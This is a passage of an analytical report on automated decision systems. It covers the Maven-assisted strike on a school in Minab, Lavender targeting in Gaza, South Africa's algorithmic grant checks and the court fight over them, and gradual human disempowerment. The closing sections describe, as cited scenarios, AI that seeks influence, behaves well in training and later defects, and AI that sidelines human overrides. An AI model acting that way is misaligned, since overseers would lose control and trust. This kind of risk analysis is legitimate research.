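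| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | 14 |

These figures measure how fast the strikes landed, not how fast people approved them. Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, and that many of the targets were pre-planned. Twenty-five people could do 1,000 hours of review in an ordinary working week, so the American military had enough staff to check the first day's targets properly. The 86-second figure therefore does not show that it failed to do so.

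The number of people assigned to look for civilians is a better sign of how much checking took place. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to the Los Angeles Times. CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. At an hour per target and eight hours a day, that person would have needed 125 days to review the first day's strikes.

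Software that saves time could in principle allow more careful review. Suppose a team has 80 staff hours, and each target takes four hours to prepare and one to review. The team can handle 16 targets. If software cuts preparation to five minutes, the team can review each of those 16 targets for almost five hours, or keep the one-hour review and handle about 74. Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, report a warning from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, that "Type A" personalities may use the extra time to make more decisions instead of better ones.

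### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. There is no final count, and Iranian state media give a total of 168.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

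The old classification was still in place in February 2026, when staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. The civilian-harm staff did not review the site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years.

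### Was Maven to blame?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI as the causes given in press reports that cite American officials.

The evidence for outdated intelligence is the strongest, because anyone can look at the satellite images. The phrase "ignored warnings" may be slightly unfair to the people who planned the strike, since they may never have seen the analyst's note. The analyst had no effective way to correct the record that mattered.

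The claim about AI depends on the anonymous officials, who said that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information and that it was not clear why. That expectation would be automation bias. Palantir replies that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have met the contract's requirements while its users relied on it for something it did not do. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, so the check was feasible. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

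A competing account blames only people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who said the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had built up over decades. By this account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and people would have reviewed a fixed site like Minab one or two days before the strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd could have asked for software to compare old and new images. An internet search might also have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

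Albergotti wrote in March, before the investigators' account emerged, and his sources were less close to the inquiry. But that account also supports part of his argument. The error was in the database long before anyone entered the site into Maven, and an older method of compiling the list could have included the school too. American forces killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 after misidentifying a target. Maven seems to have removed the hours of preparation in which somebody might have looked at a recent picture.

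It is also unclear what part Claude played, if any. CENTCOM uses Claude inside Maven, but no public evidence connects Claude to the choice of this school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and thought the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". He is probably right, but the principle does not require the human to have any information the software lacks.

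### The unpublished findings

In September 2026 a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported that the strike appeared to be a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It considered the failure to verify this reckless rather than merely negligent. The State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

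The investigators reportedly described a building with an old label, while the mission's account also includes a claim about a commander. Someone may have combined the label and the claim, but if the intelligence about the commander was recent, stale data cannot be the whole explanation, and it would matter who or what produced that intelligence.

By early March, a preliminary internal Pentagon review had found that the United States was probably responsible for the Iran school strike, and a full investigation began that month. Senators and other lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September officials said that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while a spokesperson said it was still under way. By 26 November the Pentagon had still published nothing. Without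 the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven itself proposed the site or only ranked an entry that staff had supplied, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether a fuller review would have stopped the strike.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Maven's reported suggestions were mostly places. Lavender, by contrast, reportedly scored people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described the system as follows:

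1. Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then rated almost every resident of Gaza on how likely he or she was to be one.
2. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.
3. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved the broad use of its lists.
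4. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had little or no connection to a militant group. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour each. A check of the target's sex could catch a mistake only when the system had picked a woman, so the error rate after review would have stayed close to 10%. That is lower than the share of wrong flags in any of the fraud checks described earlier, but an air strike can't be reversed the way HMRC could restore a family's child benefit after a mistake.

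The Israeli military disputes the central claims, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The military also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike.

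The two sides may be describing the same software. They disagree mostly about how officers used it, and a rule can require independent examination even if officers skip it. The six officers had direct experience, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders have seen neither the sample behind the 90% figure nor any log of how long approvals took. The military could rebut the 20-second claim by releasing a redacted log.

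Some of the officers said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, often while he was at home with his family. The military denies having had a policy of killing people in their homes. If the officers are right, many of the civilians who died would have been killed even if Lavender had made no errors, because commanders had set a limit that allowed those deaths. Lavender still contributed by supplying thousands of names, which gave commanders many more occasions to use that limit. No public data separate these deaths from those of people whom Lavender marked by mistake.

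### Could better targeting spare civilians?

There is a good case that software could reduce civilian casualties. Lewis says that, in his experience, these casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software can check assumptions about thousands of sites at once. A program that compared every entry on a target list with the previous month's satellite images and with public maps would probably have flagged the school in Minab. Human analysts had about nine years to correct the record and did not. Armies will choose targets with or without software, so it should be compared with tired people working from old files.

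But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 2% to 1%, but also lets a commander strike 1,000 targets instead of 200. The number of wrong strikes rises from 4 to 10. Supporters can answer that a faster campaign may save lives by ending a war sooner, but the Iran war is poor evidence for this, since Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

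To show that targeting software spares civilians, a military would need to count civilian deaths per strike with and without it, for similar targets in similarly crowded places. It would also have to report total civilian deaths, because of the effect in the example above. People outside the unit that carried out the strikes should do the counting, and they would need to visit sites or examine images afterwards rather than assume that everyone killed was a combatant. It would help to know how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, and how many approved targets in a random sample prove wrong on a second look.

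Neither the United States nor Israel has published figures like these. Lewis thinks checking results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because without it "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse". Hegseth cut the teams that included the American staff best placed to do this checking.

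## Can a harmful system be corrected or removed once it is in place?

The best recent test comes from South Africa. Since May 2020 the government has paid the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about US$23) a month, to working-age adults with little or no income. People apply online, and software decides whether they are poor enough. In January 2025 a High Court judge ruled that the software's checks were unconstitutional, but almost two years later the agency that pays the grant is still running them.

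### How the South African checks work

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) first checked applications against government records that were often out of date, including the tax and unemployment insurance databases. Of 3.3 million early rejections, SASSA made 2.1 million because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance records. It later said up to 85% of those 2.1 million rejections may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*.

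In 2022 SASSA also began checking every applicant's bank account. Brenton van Vrede, who manages its grant operations, described the method to investigators, according to *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* by May (2026). SASSA sends the banks a file of names each month. The banks add up the deposits into each account and report whether the total exceeds the income limit, which has been R624 since August 2022. Van Vrede thinks errors are unlikely because the program only adds up deposits.

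The bank check may well add up deposits correctly, but it counts every deposit as income. Buhle Sibya, a mother in KwaZulu-Natal, lost her grant in January 2023 after she received R1,000 towards her own mother's burial. The check treats a single deposit as a regular wage, which is roughly the opposite of Robodebt's averaging mistake.

Appeals were of little use, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting evidence that they had not provided with the application. Jason Brickhill, a lawyer for the groups that sued, told the appeal court that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. That figure does not show how many refusals were wrong, since an appeal decided on the same records will nearly always have the same result. Brickhill also cited sources that put wrongful exclusions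 as high as 33% of applicants. The groups had cited a similar estimate from 2021 in the High Court, but it was inferred from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, so the true error rate is uncertain.

According to the court papers, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, when the new rules arrived, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. About 69% of applicants succeeded in both months, so nearly all of the fall in approvals came from fewer people applying, not from the bank check rejecting a larger share. The new rules required everyone to reapply online under a lower income limit. By March 2023 the approval rate had dropped to 59%, although the government had raised the limit by then, so the checks may have excluded more people later.

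### The ruling and the appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign, sued in 2023. In the Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala agreed with them on almost every point. He struck down the database checks and the bank check, allowed people to apply at SASSA's offices, and let them submit new evidence on appeal. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude a burial contribution. He also found the grant's value and the income limit invalid, and gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising them. The state had asked for about two years to fix the problems.

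The government argued that spending on this scale needs safeguards and that no other method proves a person's income as reliably. It also said that ignoring one-off payments could cost up to R60 billion a year. Twala accepted that the risk of abuse was serious, but concluded that the state kept the bank check to reduce the number of recipients. This conclusion has some support, since the Department of Social Development had said that it introduced the check to stay within a budget of R44 billion.

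The government appealed in February 2025, which suspended the ruling that the system was unlawful. On 1 March, five weeks after the judgment, new contracts began under which six banks will carry out the checks until July 2027. The contracts also expanded the system to other grants, including those for children, older people and disabled people, and SASSA can now have these recipients' bank accounts checked every six months.

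The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 26 November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant. At the hearing, the department's counsel argued that payments would stop if the court changed the method, because the department would have to redesign an online-only programme.

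An earlier South African case weakens that argument. The Constitutional Court found that SASSA had unlawfully awarded Cash Paymaster Services a contract to pay social grants nationwide. The court declared the contract invalid but suspended the declaration so that people would still receive their money. A court can therefore order a replacement without cutting anyone off. But the company kept operating under the unlawful contract in the meantime, and the judges were still dealing with its profits more than a decade after the litigation began. In *Case CCT 48/18* (2026), the court ordered the company, by then in liquidation, to refund R81 million.

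### What the law protects, and what it misses

Twala relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. In an opinion piece for Daily Maverick, two lawyers point out that South Africa also has a data protection law that limits purely automated decisions. Many countries rely mainly on laws of this kind.

The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the person consents, a contract requires the decision, or national law authorises it. The last exception matters most for public benefits, since a legislature can use it to permit the systems that people might want to challenge.

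The word "solely" leaves another gap, because an institution can put an employee between the software and the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. This is sensible, since otherwise the supplier and the bank could each blame the other. But a rejected applicant still has to find out how strongly the bank relied on the score, and only the bank knows how often its staff depart from it.

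The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems used for purposes such as benefits, hiring, credit and policing as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

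The Act is of limited use against systems already in place. As adopted, it covers an existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a system like Robodebt or a program that adds up deposits and compares the total with R624.

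Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old law banned solely automated decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions. The new one permits them if the organisation informs people, lets them object and offers human review. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health information. A safeguard that starts after the decision does not help a family during the weeks before a review, though supporters can fairly say that the safeguards matter more than the ban. Neither version would cover HMRC's child benefit suspensions if, as HMRC says, its staff genuinely made each decision.

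The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state rules are patchy. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. From January 2027, California's privacy regulator will require businesses to give people notice of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and in many cases to let them opt out. California's rules apply only where the technology wholly or largely replaces human judgment, and they do not bind public agencies.

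Most of these rights also depend on individual complaints. Australian tribunals cancelled individual Robodebts without stopping the scheme. A Dutch court ended the whole SyRI system by ruling on the law behind it.

### Do registers, audits and assessments prevent harm?

There is little evidence that they do, partly because nobody seems to have compared similar agencies with and without them. Most of the existing evidence is about whether institutions comply.

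Public registers, including the Dutch one, are often too incomplete to warn anyone. Audit rules have a similar problem. New York City requires employers to publish audit results for certain hiring tools every year, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it lets employers judge whether their tools are covered. Either way, job applicants can rarely use the law to learn about these tools.

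An audit works better when outsiders get the data and can choose what to measure, as in the pymetrics study. Impact assessments had mixed results in the cases already described. HMRC's assessment of its child benefit check did not prevent the wrongful suspensions, but Amsterdam's tests of its welfare model led the city to drop it. This seems to be because Amsterdam measured the model's errors and the official in charge was willing to cancel it. Requiring a written assessment does not ensure that either of these will happen.

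### Who gets systems cancelled

Governments do withdraw these systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022), a study from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Often the agency doubted that the system worked. Court cases, press investigations and protests also contributed to these decisions, frequently in combination.

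*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. It describes a common sequence in which somebody discovers a harm, works out the cause, publicises it and argues with the algorithm's owner, who then decides whether to stop using it. Robodebt fits this sequence fairly well. Critics had completed the first three steps by December 2016, and the argument with the government took almost three more years.

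Neither study can show how easy it is to cancel a system. Nobody has a full list of the systems in use, so the 61 cancelled ones could be a large or tiny share of those that cause harm. Both studies also depend on cases that left a public record, so they may miss agencies that quietly dropped a bad program or quietly kept one.

How easily a harmful system can be removed seems to depend heavily on what happens to people when it stops. Australia could end Robodebt in a day because nobody depended on its false debt notices. Amsterdam could drop its model because caseworkers were still screening applications and kept doing so. In South Africa, the software that wrongly refuses some people also approves millions of others, so anyone who wants to switch it off needs another way to pay those millions the next month.

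### What makes removal hard

Institutions usually change their procedures to suit a system. SASSA designed the grant for a lockdown, when staff could not meet applicants, and it never built the offices or hired the people that another method would need. SASSA's lawyer said in August that its staff could never replace a system that reaches 15 million people a month.

He is probably right about replacing the whole system. If officials spent 15 minutes a month on each of 15 million people, the work would take 3.75 million hours, or about 25,000 employees working 150 hours each. Hearing a million appeals at the same pace would take about 1,700 employees. That is a large and expensive workforce, but the government could probably keep the software for the first decision and let people explain a deposit to an official afterwards. If proper appeals reduced wrongful refusals, fewer people would need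 to appeal.

Supplier contracts add to the delay. SASSA's agreements with the banks run to July 2027 whatever the appeal court decides, though a court could set them aside. An agency may also have to pay for a new system, as Michigan did when it replaced MiDAS.

Budgets can also make a harmful system harder to correct or remove, because a finance ministry may already have included the savings in its plans. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* reports that South Africa's Treasury expects to save R13.1 billion over three years from stronger identity and eligibility checks on social grants. The High Court has struck down rules for one of these, the Social Relief of Distress grant. If the ruling stands, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify, and the grant's annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. The Treasury therefore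 has a strong reason to defend the rules.

Savings can also include money that people should have received. Daily Maverick's *Digital Profiteers (Part 3)* (2026) reports that SASSA flagged more than 420,000 social grant recipients for review in the last financial year and claimed to have saved R1 billion. But GroundUp's *Most social grant fraud involves officials, not beneficiaries, report says* reports that many grants appear to end because recipients do not complete the review, not because anyone has proved fraud. If some of those people were eligible, correcting the error will look like a loss in the budget.

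### Do staff lose the skills to take over?

To remove a system, an institution also needs people who can still do the work without it. The clearest measurement of this ability comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall, but it is worrying that a change could appear so quickly.

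Pilots have used automation for much longer than caseworkers. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position and noticing a failed instrument. If caseworkers are similar, they might still remember how to fill in a form but forget which questions to ask to find out that a deposit was for a funeral. Nobody seems to have tested this in a benefits office.

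Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way to spot the danger early. The three work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and they call the accumulating problem "automation debt". Each step in a process may be safe to automate by itself, but together the steps can leave nobody who knows how to run it by hand. Their measure is

automation density = working time of the automated steps / working time of all steps

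If a loan process takes 100 minutes of work and the bank automates steps that account for 85 of those minutes, the density is 0.85. The proposed warning starts at 0.80, unless the law requires a human to be involved in at least one of the remaining steps.

The idea is useful, but the threshold comes from expert judgment at one bank and the examples are invented. The exemption also seems too generous, since legally required human involvement can be a formality, as it was in the Dutch student grants office. A better test might be to have staff handle a random sample of cases each month without the system. This would keep them in practice and show whether they could still take over.

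### Do these systems destroy institutions?

Some scholars think that the damage goes much deeper than a loss of skills. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. The authors, both law professors at Boston University, mean by an institution the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, and not a particular hospital. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

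1. Institutions last because people pass on expertise, make decisions through accountable roles in which others can object, and build commitment by working together.
2. AI systems invite people to hand over skilled work, which erodes expertise.
3. They automate choices, which removes the points at which somebody might stop and disagree.
4. They replace contact between people, which weakens the shared commitment.
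5. These effects follow from using the systems as designed, so better intentions will not prevent them.

Hartzog and Silbey's argument covers predictive tools and automated decision systems as well as chatbots, so it applies to most of the cases described here, though perhaps not to simple rules like Robodebt's.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. He argues that they compare AI with an ideal of how institutions should work. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman recommends sorting good uses from bad ones and weighing harms against benefits. Paul Horwitz, who sets out both sides in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are in effect calling for precaution, because they believe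 the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. He also notes that trust in institutions was falling long before these systems arrived.

The claim about decisions has the most support. Robodebt removed the officer who used to read the file, and South Africa's rules prevented applicants from telling anyone what a deposit was for. The colonoscopy study gives some support to the claim about expertise, but the child welfare workers in Allegheny County kept their judgment and used it to overrule a faulty score. That is hard to reconcile with the view that damage follows from the design alone. The cases here provide very little evidence about isolation.

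Perlman's question is useful to both sides. Before 2020 South Africa had no grant for working-age adults without work, and an online system was probably the only way to create one during a lockdown. Compared with no grant, the system did a great deal of good. But by 2022 the realistic alternative was the same grant with help at an office and appeals that allowed new evidence, and the system looks much worse compared with that. Human procedures can also be bad, as when Dutch officials gave women smaller grants.

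The phrase "death sentence" goes well beyond the evidence. Courts, journalists and campaigners ended Robodebt and SyRI, so some institutions could still correct others. Precaution makes the most sense when an agency is about to give up its old procedure, because South Africa is finding that step hard to undo. Cost-benefit analysis is a reasonable guide for a tool that staff can stop using the next day.

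## Could people lose control of their institutions for good?

South Africa could still replace its grant checks if it hired enough people to hear appeals. People would lose control of an institution for good only if no such option remained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might destroy or permanently damage civilisation, sets two conditions for this outcome. People must lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates, and they must have no realistic way to regain it. Relying heavily on AI does not by itself meet either condition.

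Researchers have described two main ways people could permanently lose control of their institutions. In one, people lose influence because institutions no longer need them, even though nobody seizes power. In the other, a small group uses AI to take over a state and can then rule it without anyone else's cooperation.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system disobeying them. Their reasoning has six steps:

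1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, the need for people shrinks. Deliberate steering gets weaker too, since a strike has no effect on an employer who doesn't need the strikers.
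4. Some markets and governments already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

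Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and workers receive about 60% of its income, so people do most of the work and buy most of what it produces. They add that even the worst governments in history needed people, which gave their subjects some leverage, and that regimes failing to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

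The loss could be mild or severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where society is going. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art than before but have little influence over the countries they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy appears prosperous.

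### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The argument about the state concerns three things that governments now get from people.

A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If AI produced most of the output, the government would depend on AI companies' profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army.

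Oil states are a useful but imperfect comparison. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of revenue does not by itself determine whether its people keep control. Iran's monarchy relied largely on oil revenue, yet it fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army stopped defending it. An oil state still needs people to run its oil fields and police its streets. A state with enough capable AI might not need people for such work, so the comparison may understate the problem in that respect.

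The second is force. Governments can't treat their soldiers and police, or the families they come from, too badly, because those forces could overthrow them or stand aside while somebody else did. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders, and the population can revolt. AI-controlled weapons would weaken the first two checks, and AI surveillance could let a government stop an uprising before it became dangerous.

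The third is making and applying law. Officials, judges and police officers use discretion, so their sense of what is reasonable affects how a law works in practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians might still vote on legislation, but that AI would suggest it, draft it and explain existing law to them. Laws could then become too complex for citizens to understand without AI.

### Why governments would go along with it

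Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to be one reason governments replace people with AI, since a state that relies on people for its defence or economic planning could fall behind one that doesn't. Cost is another reason, because AI can work around the clock and apply a new rule almost at once. Governments also want control, and a well-controlled AI system would not take bribes, build a power base or object on grounds of conscience, as an official may. Edi Rama made a similar case for Diella, saying that technology has no friends.

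Companies face the same pressure from competitors. A firm whose staff check every decision may lose business to one that skips the checks. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which reduces human ability before AI has fully replaced it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which the same process happens in government. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, delegate more, lose the ability to do the work and finally cannot contest what the systems decide. The scenario is speculation about 2049, though its first stage resembles the reasoning behind Robodebt.

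A loss of control might also be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons could shrink in steps too small to notice until people had given up their authority. It suggests tracking control over time with the statistical methods that forecasters use, but someone would first have to define what to measure.

### Can one part of society rescue another?

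Democratic governments can regulate companies, and voters can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

They also argue that a remedy may only move the problem. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. People can then buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI soon, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. That seems sensible, because voters have more leverage now than they would have later. But the revenue would make the state more like an oil state, so the tax would need strong legal guarantees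 about who gets the money.

A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Culture matters here because it shapes what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for cases in which a chatbot leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. It describes the loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than anything that happens in a single conversation. If people working with AI produce results that don't reflect human values but still outcompete people working alone, important work could drift away from those values.

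In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power, raises a good question about this part of the argument. If the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another and all three now work fairly well, why wouldn't they keep one another working well? One of the paper's authors replied that they could easily make one another worse instead. Neither shows which is more likely. The answer seems to depend on whether people lose their economic position first, so what happens to wages and property matters a lot.

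### Other accounts of losing control slowly

The idea is older than the 2025 paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people might lose control if they failed to make AI systems try to do what their operators want.

The first comes from goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is soon visible, but it can't easily teach a system to help Bob work out whether he should. As institutions rely more on such systems, they get better at the measurable goals and neglect the others. An automated police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would correct the measures until the arrangement became too complicated for them to understand. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

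SASSA's habit of counting ended grants as savings is a small present-day example of a measure replacing its purpose.

In Christiano's other scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They perform well during training because good performance leads people to use and trust them. They might behave well for years, then stop during a war or disaster, when people could no longer recover from many failures at once. People could also lose control quietly, with leaders discovering that an automated army or bureaucracy doesn't follow their orders.

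Christiano's scenarios depend on a failure to align AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each system were aligned with its designer's intentions, because the pressure to replace people would remain.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative risk consists of many smaller harms that weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Her example, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Her scenario ends in collapse, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the economy and the state may keep running smoothly without regard for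 people.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose control even without competition. A single AI system with a correctly specified goal of looking after people's welfare could rationally leave them with formal authority but no real power, because human overrides hinder the system whatever its goal.

### Would people still own everything?

Davidson doubts that people would lose their economic power. If AI does all the work, people lose their wages but still own the companies, the land and the computers, so the income still goes to them. They can have AI invest it. Even if AI systems earned wages, he argues, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to little more than the cost of running them. Governments could also tax what was left.

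To see how much this objection proves, suppose 100 people have a total income of 100, of which 60 is wages, shared equally, and 40 is income from capital. The richest ten own 70% of the capital.

| | Income of the richest 10 | Income of the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 6 + 28 = 34 | 54 + 12 = 66 |
| AI does all the work | 70 | 30 |

In both rows, people receive all of the income. But when AI does the work, the other 90 lose more than half of theirs, and the economy would have to grow to 2.2 times its size to make up for the loss. Davidson accepts this point. He thinks a small group of people will probably end up with most of the power, and that the paper does not show how everyone could lose it.

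One of the paper's authors replied that ownership also depends on the state to enforce it. Another participant, answering on that author's behalf, added that a person who loses their savings but can still work will recover, while a person who lives only on savings may starve. So property rights would matter more in a world without wages, and people would have less leverage if the state stopped protecting those rights.

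The authors also distinguish between owning money and controlling it. HMRC, the tax authority behind the British child benefit suspensions, is formally His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs duties for medieval kings, who had a large say in the rates and could spend the proceeds. The king now has essentially no say in either. In the same way, people could nominally own a company whose AI systems made every decision. This could happen, but when kings lost control of the tax money, Parliament took over and the money kept serving human purposes. The comparison would support the paper's conclusion only if control passed to no person.

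### Would leaders notice and stop it?

It is harder to explain how the people at the top would lose their power. Davidson points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that perhaps a few dozen people control them. These people deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward the others for cooperating and punish them for cheating. If they had solved alignment, they could also ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. Because the process would be slow, they would have time to respond.

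He also doubts that a half-aligned AI would stay that way. If it were roughly trustworthy, people could set millions of copies to work on making AI more trustworthy. If it weren't trustworthy, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Carl Shulman made much the same objection to Christiano in 2019.

The paper gives several replies. Leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones. Some people might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI run things afterwards, and anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage. Rivals who want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct. Finally, safer AI may perform worse, so competition could lead people to use unsafe systems even if they knew how to build safe ones.

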